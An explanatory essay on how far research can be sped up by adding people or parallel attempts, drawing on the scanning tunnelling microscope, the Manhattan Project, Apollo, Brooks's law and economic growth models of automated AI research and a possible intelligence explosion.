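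Chipmakers can also produce several generations of chips without new lithography machines that use shorter wavelengths. Manufacturers used 193-nanometre light for every advanced generation between 2001 and 2019. They made finer lines by putting water between the lens and the wafer and, later, by printing one pattern in two or more passes, though each extra pass took more time and money.

### Microscopes and the science behind them

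Scientific instruments depend on discoveries as well as on earlier instruments. Ordinary microscopes cannot show details much smaller than half a wavelength of light, or about 200 nanometres. In the early 1930s Ernst Ruska passed this limit with the electron microscope, which forms images with beams of electrons. Half a century later, Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer of IBM built the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which uses a quantum effect that allows electrons to cross, or "tunnel" through, a narrow gap that they don't have the energy to jump.

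An STM holds a metal needle less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the tunnelling current between them. The current falls about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres the gap widens. As the needle moves across the surface, a control circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current constant, and the recorded heights form a picture of the surface.

Binnig and Rohrer, in *Scanning tunneling microscopy from birth to adolescence*, describe how the instrument and the science then improved each other. They wanted to see how atoms are arranged on a silicon surface, but their samples were too rough. In autumn 1982 they followed a surface scientist's advice to stop cleaning the silicon by bombarding it with ions, and the atomic pattern appeared. The images ruled out every model theorists had proposed, although one came close. Theorists also used Binnig and Rohrer's images of gold to test the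 first detailed theories of how the microscope works.

Using the microscope also taught researchers about one of its own parts, the piezoelectric ceramic that moved the needle. Such a ceramic changes length when a voltage is applied, and tunnelling experiments were the first to show that it moves smoothly over distances smaller than an atom.

### Did the scanning tunnelling microscope skip generations?

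The closest earlier instrument was the topografiner, which Russell Young and his colleagues built at the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. Like the STM, it had a needle, piezoelectric ceramics and a control circuit. But its needle stayed further from the surface, and NIST's *The Topografiner* gives the instrument's resolution across the surface as 400 nanometres. By 1982 the STM could sometimes resolve 0.5 nanometres, an 800-fold improvement. At a factor of 3 per generation, that would have taken about six generations, but Binnig and Rohrer did it with one new kind of instrument.

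This was possible because they did not have to make a needle accurate to one atom. The best needles had a radius of about 100 nanometres, and both teams at first expected this to limit the resolution. But a needle's end is rough, and the current falls steeply with distance. A point two atoms further from the surface carries about a millionth of the current, so the single atom closest to the surface carries almost all of it.

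The STM's improvement over other kinds of microscope was much smaller. The field-ion microscope had already shown individual atoms on the tips of fine needles, and electron microscopes had reached the atomic scale. The STM's advantages were that it was simple and cheap and worked on many more surfaces. But its invention did not depend on those microscopes. Binnig and Rohrer had no experience in microscopy and recall that they hardly knew what field-ion microscopy was.

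The STM's builders did not need the topografiner either. By their own account, they learned of Young's paper about two years after they started, shortly before their first images, although IBM describes them as building on his work. They did need vacuum equipment, piezoelectric ceramics, sensitive electronics and liquid helium, all of which other people had already developed for other purposes. They did not have to work through generations of needle microscopes, but they still relied on the generations of tools that had led to each of those parts.

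They also tried to skip a step and failed. Their first design was meant to work in an extreme vacuum at very low temperatures. They spent a year building and testing it, but found it too complicated and never used it. They then built a much cruder instrument with a glass vessel and a lot of adhesive tape. It gave the first clear evidence of tunnelling in March 1981, 27 months after they had the idea, and they did it without extra staff or funding. The main problems with the first design took seven years to solve.

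An STM might have been possible about ten years earlier. By 1971 Young's team had measured tunnelling currents with the topografiner, but could not make images with them because the control circuit became unstable. Young had correctly diagnosed the fault and planned to fix it, and NIST's account suggests that this fix alone might have been enough to produce an STM. A shorter NIST page instead names vibration as the remaining barrier. Managers ended the project in July 1971 to concentrate on calibration standards for the microchip industry, so nobody found out which explanation was right.

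Seeing individual atoms with a microscope is also much easier than manufacturing to 0.1 nanometres. Binnig and Rohrer hoped that the STM would eventually handle atoms as well as show them, and researchers have since used STMs to move atoms one at a time. But a gram of silicon contains about 2 × 10^22 atoms, so a needle that placed a million atoms per second would take about 680 million years to assemble it. A billion needles working in parallel would take about eight months, but someone would first have to develop the tools to make and control them.

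## How much time have crash programmes saved?

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography had few researchers and little money in its first decade, so its history does not show how fast a well-funded effort would have gone. Crash programmes are closer to an experiment, because a government decides that speed matters more than cost, hires as many people as it can use, and often pursues several approaches at once. The time such a programme takes is an upper limit on how long the work had to take.

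### Several attempts at one step

Suppose that one stage of a research programme has a fixed minimum of 6 months, perhaps to build the apparatus, followed by a search that takes 24 months on average. The search has the same chance of succeeding each month, however long it has already gone on, so its length follows what mathematicians call an exponential distribution. One team needs 30 months on average. If N independent teams search at once, a success somewhere is N times as likely at any moment, so the average wait for the first one is 24/N months. The stage therefore takes

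6 + 24/N months.

If the programme has ten such stages in a row, and all the teams start each stage from the previous winner's result, the totals are as follows.

| Independent teams | One stage (months) | Ten stages (months) | Ten stages (team-months of work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 84 | 840 |
| 100 | 6.24 | 62.4 | 6,240 |
| No limit | 6 | 60 | no limit |

The first nine extra teams save 216 months. All further teams together can save at most 24 more, because extra teams shorten only the search, not the fixed minimum.

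Even the first saving depends on an early success being possible. If the search is equally likely to take any time from 12 to 36 months, its average is still 24 months, but ten teams shorten the stage only to about 20 months, and no number of teams can shorten it to less than 18. The teams also have to be independent, because if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they will all fail.

The economist Richard Nelson gave a more realistic example in 1961, which Scherer (2011) extended in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. An air force wants a new fighter. It can build and test a prototype of any design in 20 months for $10 million. The tests have a 40% chance of showing a good design, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another 50 months and $100 million. The air force builds one or more prototypes at the same time and finishes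 a good design if it finds one.

| Prototypes built at once | Average cost ($ million) | Average time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 58 |
| 2 | 88 | 50.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 |

The second prototype saves time and money because it often spares the air force from finishing a poor design. Each further prototype saves less time than the last, and the average time cannot fall below 40 months, since even a good design needs 20 months of testing and 20 of development. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

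Scherer points out that Nelson left out the cheapest plan, to build prototypes one at a time and stop at the first good one. With up to three attempts, this costs $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. In an earlier paper, *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966), he considered approaches that each have a 5% chance of success. The cheapest schedule that gives a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods is to try 6 approaches in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping once one succeeds. On average this takes 2.9 periods and 23 attempts. Trying all 60 in the first period would be almost three times as fast but cost 2.6 times as much.

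Trying approaches in sequence has a further advantage when each failure helps researchers choose the next attempt. Simultaneous attempts can also duplicate one another. When Scherer simulated 100 random throws at a dartboard with 100 prizes, about 36 throws hit a prize that an earlier throw had hit. This is nearly the same as the share of Price's apples that nobody picked, because both the throws and the picks were random.

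In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson recommended trying several approaches in parallel when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Researchers at RAND, where he worked, concluded that the benefit of additional attempts falls quickly after the third or fourth. Their main example was the atomic bomb.

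### The Manhattan Project

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor makes from the rest. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the rest and only about 1% lighter, so they are very hard to separate. By May 1942, American scientists were considering four methods. Three would separate out uranium-235: forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers, spinning it in centrifuges, and bending beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets. The fourth was to make plutonium.

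*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) recounts that the committee in charge could not tell which method was best and recommended pursuing all four at full speed. One of its leaders, James Conant, reasoned that unforeseen delays could make one method take six months or a year longer than another, so anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". His worry was sensible, since according to Scherer the centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but the project cancelled it eleven months later, after parts kept failing in trials.

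Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge in September 1942, also overlapped steps that would normally follow one another. On 1 December he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works, a day before Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first nuclear chain reaction. Builders broke ground for the magnetic separation plant in Tennessee on 18 February 1943, a month before its design was final. In October 1942, before work on either plant began, scientists had told Groves that their estimate of how much material a bomb needed might be ten times too high or too low.

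The project also skipped the pilot plants that engineers normally build first. In late 1943 the magnetic plant's vacuum tanks leaked, its welds failed and its magnets short-circuited. The first four production units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant would probably have revealed many of these faults, but building and running it would have taken time too.

By spring 1944 no separation method was producing enough highly enriched uranium. In June, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested adding thermal diffusion, a method the project had earlier passed over. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the magnetic plant could use the product as its raw material. Groves ordered a plant to be built in 90 days. By April 1945 the best arrangement was to pass uranium through thermal diffusion, then the porous barriers, then the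 magnets. Having several partly successful methods was useful because each fell short in a different way. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, observes that the rival methods had become successive stages of one process.

Plutonium is the clearest example of what money could not speed up. Los Alamos had planned a bomb that worked like a gun, firing one piece of plutonium into another. This works only if the pieces meet before neutrons from spontaneous fission (atoms splitting on their own) start the reaction. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor and found a rate of spontaneous fission five times as high as in earlier samples from a particle accelerator. By July it was clear that the gun design would not work with plutonium. Oppenheimer moved most of the laboratory's resources to implosion, in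 which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides.

| Stage on the plutonium route | Dates | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| From first chain reaction to reactor-made plutonium at Los Alamos | December 1942 to April 1944 | 16 |
| Measuring it and abandoning the gun | April to July 1944 | 3 |
| Designing the implosion bomb | July 1944 to February 1945 | 7 |
| Preparing and carrying out the test | February to July 1945 | 5 |

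Nobody could have measured reactor-made plutonium before a reactor had made some, however many physicists were available. But this chain could have taken less than 31 months. A small group had been working on implosion as a backup since 1943, and a larger group might have shortened the third stage. Without that early work, the stage would presumably have taken longer.

The project spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. It tested the plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August. Since the two routes finished only three weeks apart, pursuing both did little to bring forward the date of the first bomb. Nobody could have known this in advance. In mid-1944 Los Alamos had a workable design for a uranium bomb but too little uranium, and a source of plutonium but no workable design for a plutonium bomb. Either route might have failed, so pursuing both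 mainly protected the project against a much longer delay.

Overlapping the steps probably saved more time. Lenfle thinks that with less time pressure, the project's leaders would have done more fundamental research first and the bomb would have taken years longer. No other country provides a clean comparison. German scientists made little progress during the war, but their government never organised a coherent effort. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but it had started its main effort later than the United States.

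### Apollo

The American Moon programme saved time in a different way. President Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, and astronauts landed in July 1969, at a cost of about $25 billion. NASA used paper studies to compare several ways of reaching the Moon, but in 1962 it chose one and did not develop the others at full scale.

Engineers had expected to test the Saturn V rocket in steps, first flying the bottom stage with dummy upper stages, then replacing the dummies with working stages one at a time. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed programme, removed several rounds of testing from the critical path by deciding to fly all three working stages together on the first launch. That launch succeeded in November 1967, and the third carried astronauts around the Moon in December 1968.

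NASA still ran some rounds of testing in sequence. Between December 1968 and July 1969 it flew four crewed missions, each relying on what the previous ones had shown. A large workforce could prepare several rockets at once, which shortened the gap between missions to about two months. But the landing crew could not learn from the dress rehearsal in lunar orbit until it had taken place.

### What does it cost to go faster?

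Economists measure the cost of speed with an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises for each 1% cut in time. In the ten-stage example, N teams do 6N + 24 team-months of work on each stage, and the elasticity for small cuts is N/4, which gives 0.25 with one team, 2.5 with ten and 25 with a hundred. In this model, a low elasticity means that the project can still be shortened a lot, while a very high one means that it is already close to its minimum duration.

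This is hard to measure because nobody can run the same project at two speeds. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, examined 29 product innovations, including how far firms overlapped their stages and whether, by managers' own estimates, a different pace would have been more profitable. Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, studied twenty projects to set up factories abroad with American technology and found that finishing sooner cost more. The same percentage cut in time raised costs by a larger percentage in large projects and in those using technology that nobody had yet used commercially.

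A much larger study found the opposite. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) analysed 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010 and estimated that finishing one month sooner would have saved $6.3 million on average. Only 12% of the projects would have cost more. This need not contradict the earlier results, because firms pay for staff and offices for as long as a project runs, so up to a point finishing sooner saves money. Most of these firms seem to have been working more slowly than that point. Scherer recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, denied that there was any trade-off, because he thought the quickest approach was also the cheapest. However, oil and gas projects mostly apply known methods, so the results are weak evidence about the cost of hurrying a discovery.

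Some firms also develop technology faster than others without spending more. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, surveyed 50 Japanese and 75 American firms. The American firms estimated that they took 6% longer than Japanese firms to bring a new product or process to market and spent 10% more, while the Japanese firms put the gaps at 18% and 23%. The Japanese advantage seemed to exist only for innovations based on technology from outside the firm. Japanese firms needed about 25% less time for these than for innovations based on their own technology, while American firms needed almost as long for one as for the other. An available prerequisite therefore saved much time only for firms that could quickly turn it into a product.

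Experience seems especially hard to hurry. In *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (2021), Srikanth, Anand and Stan found that British fertility clinics that built up experience faster had lower success rates. The effect was stronger in clinics that mainly treated complex cases. One possible reason is that a doctor who treats many patients at once has to choose later treatments before seeing how earlier ones turned out.

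### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. His main reasons were that experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers and that a larger team spends more time on coordination. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, so expanding a team from five to ten people raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

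Suppose coordinating with each colleague takes up 4% of a person's working time. A team of five loses 16% of its time and does the work of 4.2 people. A team of ten loses 36% and does the work of 6.4. Output peaks at 13 people, who do the work of fewer than seven, and further recruits reduce it.

Now suppose that the team of five has four months of work left when a manager adds five newcomers. For two months the newcomers produce nothing, and each takes up half of one experienced person's time. Output during those months falls from 4.2 to 1.7, and the project finishes about three days later than it would have without them. With twelve months of work left, the same newcomers would have brought the finish forward by more than two and a half months, which is why Brooks's law has to be limited to late projects.

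Tarek Abdel-Hamid reached a similar conclusion in the 1980s with a detailed computer simulation of a real software project. Adding people always made the project more expensive, but delayed it only in some cases. Studies of larger teams in open-source software have had conflicting results. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016), by Ingo Scholtes and colleagues, found that output per developer fell as teams grew in 58 projects, while *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (2014), by Didier Sornette and colleagues, found that output per contributor rose with the number of contributors. Both measured how much code people contributed, not how soon they finished a particular program.

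Economists who model growth often summarise such losses in one number, the parallelization penalty. But the losses in Brooks's law arise when people share a task. Ten rival teams do not need to coordinate until one of them succeeds, so they avoid most of these losses, though they do much of the work ten times.

### Governments chose projects that were ready

The record of crash programmes is also biased, because governments start them when success looks possible. In his official report of 1945, quoted by Lenfle, the physicist Henry Smyth wrote that scientists already knew the main facts about fission when the Manhattan Project began. A chain reaction was clearly possible in principle, and they had identified several ways to get one. In the same report, *Chapter X. The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion* (Nuclear Weapon Archive) adds that by December 1941 scientists understood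 the theory of the porous barriers well, so engineers could define the technical problems they had to solve.

The same selection took place inside the project. Los Alamos considered a hydrogen bomb from the start, but its theory was less solid than the fission bombs'. Oppenheimer judged that it could not be ready during the war and assigned only a small group to work on it. A list of successful crash programmes therefore includes the fission bomb but not the hydrogen bomb, on which the same laboratory made much less progress in the same years.

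In 1971 the United States greatly increased its spending on cancer research, and some campaigners hoped for a cure within five years. But nobody had yet identified a human gene that causes cancer, and no general cure followed. Researchers could not develop rival cures in parallel, as Groves had done with methods of uranium separation, because they did not know what a cure would have to do.

An estimate of how much additional researchers could have sped up the bomb's development would have to include the earlier science. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. Fermi began firing neutrons at uranium in 1934 and split its atoms without realising it. According to Gosling, identifying what he had made then became a leading problem for physicists around the world, but Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not find the answer until December 1938. During those four years, physicists were interested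 in the problem and had the necessary tools and materials, since the experiment had already worked. More researchers might have noticed the mistake sooner, but only if some of them had doubted the usual explanation of the results.

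## What do growth models say if research can be divided only so far?

A crash programme shows what extra people did for one goal over a few years. Economists who study growth need a rule for all research over many decades, and most of them use some version of the same equation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β).

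Here A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research effort and δ (delta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelization penalty. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes", or lose time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, which is proportional to R^λ / A^β.

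Economists added β to explain why growth had not sped up as research expanded. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate is proportional to the amount of research. But as *second wave endogenous growth models and automation* recounts, Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen enormously over the past century while the economy's growth rate had not. Single industries show the same pattern. *Innovation Complexity Tradeoff* (2025) cites a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in which semiconductor research had grown by nearly 2,000%, yet the industry's productivity growth had stagnated. The equation fits this history if A^β rose about as fast as R^λ.

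When research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so if research effort grows by 4% a year, productivity grows by 1.25%. But λ = 0.4 and β = 1.28 would also give 1.25%. A long record of steady growth is therefore enough to estimate the ratio of λ to β, but not λ itself, and the effect of a sudden increase in researchers depends on λ. If λ is 0.4, having 50 times as many researchers makes progress only about five times as fast.

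| λ | Speedup from 50 times the researchers | Speedup from a million times the researchers | Increase in researchers needed for a 1,000-fold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 251 | 32 million |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.75 | 18.8 | 31,600 | 10,000 |

Another published exponent, 0.55, comes from Ryan Greenblatt's model of AI research, which Tadepalli uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Progress in that model is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Fifty times the labour on the same computers makes progress 8.6 times as fast, but 50 times as much of both makes it 50 times as fast. The exponent therefore reflects a shortage of computers for experiments, not duplicated work. The dependence on computing power also makes λ hard to estimate from a company's records, because a company has a reason to buy more computing power when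 its researchers become more productive. The evaluation organisation METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after allowing for the extra computing power.

### A penalty is not a ceiling

When λ is low, faster progress takes many more researchers, but the equation sets no upper limit on speed, so in theory enough researchers could make a century of progress in an afternoon. At λ = 0.4, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 32% faster, whether the number rises from ten to twenty or from ten billion to twenty billion.

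If there is a ceiling on how many researchers can work in parallel, any beyond it add nothing. At λ = 0.5 and with no ceiling, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress 1,000 times faster. If research can use at most a 10,000-fold increase at once, progress is only 100 times faster, and 990,000 of every million researchers are surplus.

The ten-stage programme in the previous section, in which each stage took 6 + 24/N months with N teams, has a ceiling of this kind. It also shows how λ can look reasonable even when there is a ceiling.

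| Increase in teams | Speedup | λ that would give this speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3.57 | 0.55 |
| 10 to 100 | 1.35 | 0.13 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 1.04 | 0.015 |

A thousand teams would finish five times as fast as one, but an economist who had seen only the first increase and assumed that λ was constant would predict that they finish about 46 times as fast.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly allows that λ could fall as the population of AI researchers grows, if they take on the most divisible tasks first and leave less and less divisible ones for newcomers. Its main estimate still keeps λ at 0.75. Under what it calls a conservative assumption about the growth of AI research effort, the paper finds that one decade could bring more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

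In a simpler calculation with the same exponents, research effort grows fivefold every year for ten years. Effort ends up almost ten million times as large, and the decade brings about 280 years' worth of progress. If nobody can use more than 10,000 times the original effort, the decade still brings about 170 years' worth. This ceiling is a thousand times lower than the final effort but reduces progress by less than half, because ideas in this calculation get harder to find so quickly. Doubling the level of technology without slowing its growth takes about nine times the research effort, so most of the unused researchers would have added little.

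### Software that speeds up its own development

A limit on how far research can be divided matters more if research increases the number of researchers. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what happens once AI can do all the research needed to improve AI software, while the stock of computers stays fixed. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, who improve the software further.

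They illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the computers can run two AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the two AIs take three months to achieve the next one, four AIs take 4.5 months to achieve the one after that, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into eight months, which growth theorists call a singularity. Physical limits would stop real software well before that point, so the useful question is whether the doublings keep getting faster for a long time.

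Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the standard equation, r equals λ/β. Once R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

The research group Epoch AI had estimated r for several kinds of software. For image recognition, its central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson thought these figures missed some kinds of improvement and guessed r was between 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments and researchers in this scenario would not.

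Their graph of future growth leaves out the parallelization penalty ("stepping on toes"), which amounts to setting λ to 1. At r = 3, each doubling then takes 63% as long as the one before, but it would take 79% as long if λ were 0.5 and r were still 3. If the first doubling took one month, the singularity would come after nearly five months instead of less than three. A parallelization penalty that leaves r unchanged therefore only delays an explosion.

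### Trammell's model

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, objects to the assumption that more research effort always helps by the same percentage. His paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* replaces it with a ceiling on the gains from parallel research, which technology can raise. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers could not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many joined the staff. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, so many more engineers would be useful.

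Trammell calls such a simulator parallelization technology, a term that covers any tool or method that lets people divide, coordinate and recombine more research at once. Another of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. If R is the research effort available and P is the most that present technology can absorb, then

effective research = the smaller of R and P.

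Effective research replaces R in the equation for progress. Researchers beyond P contribute nothing until P rises. This is the strictest possible bottleneck, equivalent to θ = −∞ in Jones's task model. A less strict version would let the surplus researchers contribute a little.

Trammell distinguishes three cases for what happens once AI has automated research. If P grows at least as fast as R, the conventional result holds, and there is a software explosion if r is above 1. If P grows more slowly than R but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth does not keep accelerating.

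A simple way to put numbers on these cases is to let P grow in proportion to A^q. While P is smaller than R, the growth rate is proportional to A^(qλ − β). The table uses λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so r = 2. It starts with P equal to R and a first doubling that takes one month. The last column shows how long software takes to become a million times better (about 20 doublings).

| Growth of the ceiling | q | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a millionfold improvement |
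|---|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | 1 or more | 16% shorter | 6 months |
| Slower, but fast enough for an explosion | 0.75 | 8% shorter | 10 months |
| Just fast enough for exponential growth | 0.5 | the same | 20 months |
| Slower still | 0.25 | 9% longer | 4.3 years |
| None | 0 | 19% longer | 13.7 years |

Only the first two rows contain a singularity. But a millionfold improvement in 20 months would still seem fast to anyone living through it, and the third row is much closer to the first two than to the last. In practice, whether growth is mathematically explosive matters less than whether the ceiling rises much more slowly than exponential growth requires.

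We can't tell from past growth which row is realistic. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to use them. If he is right, R was the smaller quantity throughout, and the record shows only that P was high enough. Semiconductor companies also had decades to improve their tools while their research effort grew about twentyfold, so we can infer little from their history about what would have happened if the extra people had all arrived in one week.

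### Experiments that take time and thinkers who must coordinate

Researchers can't run every conceivable experiment at once and keep the best result, even with many more computer chips, because, as Trammell points out, there are too many possibilities. Even if each of the 10 trillion parameters in a large AI model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would require a structure so big that light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers have to choose a tiny fraction of the possible experiments, and they choose better when they know how earlier ones turned out.

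The experiments also have what Trammell calls serial depth. Developers train an AI model through a long series of small updates, each starting from the model the last one produced. For example, 100,000 updates of 50 seconds each take 58 days. A company with more chips can train more models side by side, but once it has spread each update over as many chips as the update can use, additional chips do not shorten the 58 days. Faster chips or a training method that needed fewer updates would shorten the training.

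Eth and Davidson had considered this problem and concluded that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, developers can use part of the gain to train a model ten times as large and the rest to finish in a third of the time. If every training run is somewhat shorter than the last, the delay eventually shrinks towards nothing. In Trammell's terms, they expect software progress to raise P. This works only for gains that reduce the number of updates or make each one faster, because a gain that lets each update use fewer chips lowers the cost of training without shortening it.

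*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that if better software enlarges the research workforce only after a fixed delay, there is no singularity, whatever the value of r. Growth can still be extremely fast, because in the long run the exponent of A is multiplied by r in each period of delay. With r = 2 and a delay of three months, software that was already 10 times as good as at the start would be roughly 100 times as good three months later, 10,000 times as good after six months and 10^16 times as good after a year.

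*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a less extreme result. It suggests that there is probably a minimum time for one generation of AI to produce the next. Growth would accelerate while automation shortened the generations, then settle into a very fast exponential once they reached the minimum. This requires each generation to improve on the last by about the same factor. In the fixed-delay model, that factor keeps rising because every generation brings a much larger workforce and the standard equation lets all of it contribute. A minimum step time therefore restrains growth far more when there is also a limit on what one step can achieve, as there would be if P rose slowly.

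Trammell also attributes the limit to coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that do not overlap, learn from one another's results, spread out across the promising directions and combine what they find. He expects this to be much easier for AI than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experimental records directly. P might therefore see a large one-time rise when AI takes over from human researchers. Any later rise would have to come from further research on coordination, which is subject to the same limits as other research.

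### Bottlenecks that automation can remove

Davidson has since developed a broader model with three other economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). It describes a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5% of tasks elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough.

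This looks like a direct contradiction of Trammell, but the bottlenecks are different. A formula in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes the kind that automation removes. If people have to do the tasks that AI cannot, then even with unlimited computing power, total research capacity is at most

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where L is the human workforce, α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma), a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With σ = 0.5, the maximum is 100 times the human workforce when AI can do 90% of the tasks and 10,000 times when it can do 99%. When AI can do everything, there is no maximum. Fast automation defeats this kind of bottleneck because the ceiling rises as the list of human tasks gets shorter.

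Trammell's ceiling remains even when AI can do every task, as his model assumes, because only so much of that labour can be used at once. The two sides therefore differ in what they assume happens when research effort doubles in a fully automated field. In the standard equation, which Davidson and colleagues' model extends, doubling effort raises the rate of progress by the same percentage however large the effort already is, whereas in Trammell's model it has no effect once effort exceeds P. Both sides can be right about their own bottleneck, and if P grows as fast as research effort, Trammell's model gives the conventional answer.

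An explosion is uncertain even without his ceiling. Tadepalli simulated the standard equation with many combinations of plausible values, and software progress exploded in 49% of them. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast the efficiency of AI models is improving.

### Ways for AI to help without more researchers

Trammell lists several ways automation could speed up research that don't depend on having more researchers. One is that AI systems may quickly develop better research taste, and so need fewer rounds of experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), a comparison of AI systems with human experts, suggests this effect could be strong. It measures a model's taste as a multiplier on computing power, and finds that the multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI. An earlier assumption was about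 8 points. Using the new figure in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project raised from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which improving taste alone leads to a singularity. This result depends on extrapolating a short recent trend to systems much more capable than any *TasteVal* tested.

AI researchers are also unlikely to leave a leading laboratory to found competitors. Trammell notes that in some growth models this would help technology a great deal.

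His last factor is diversity. Copies of one AI system tend to make the same mistakes, so they are not independent attempts in the sense of the previous section. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Lack of diversity currently counts against AI, but developers can change an AI system much more easily than anyone can change a human mind, so he expects that AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones. That would raise P as well, because researchers who think differently are less likely to duplicate one another's work.

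### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell writes that hardly anyone has studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the gains measured so far from running agents in parallel are far smaller than those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, but most existing experiments were not designed to estimate a ceiling on those gains.

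Progress can slow because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way or because the remaining improvements are harder to find, and a good experiment has to separate these two causes. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. His example is NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The experimenters would look for the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat work or get in the way, then provide better coordination tools and measure how much that size changes.

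Comparing equal amounts of work would help to separate the two effects. If 100 agents working for one day get less far than ten agents working for ten days, the difficulty of the problem can't explain the gap, because both groups started from the same program and did 100 agent-days of work. The gap measures how much progress is lost by running more agents in parallel.

Trammell's paper also suggests studying the improvements that people have already made to NanoGPT's training. If ten improvements each save time regardless of the others, ten researchers could have found them simultaneously, but if the fifth helps only when the first four are in place, researchers probably had to find them in order. A programmer can test for such dependencies by deleting an early improvement from the code and checking whether the later ones still work. Historians of the bicycle can't run a similar test to see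 which later improvements depended on the chain.

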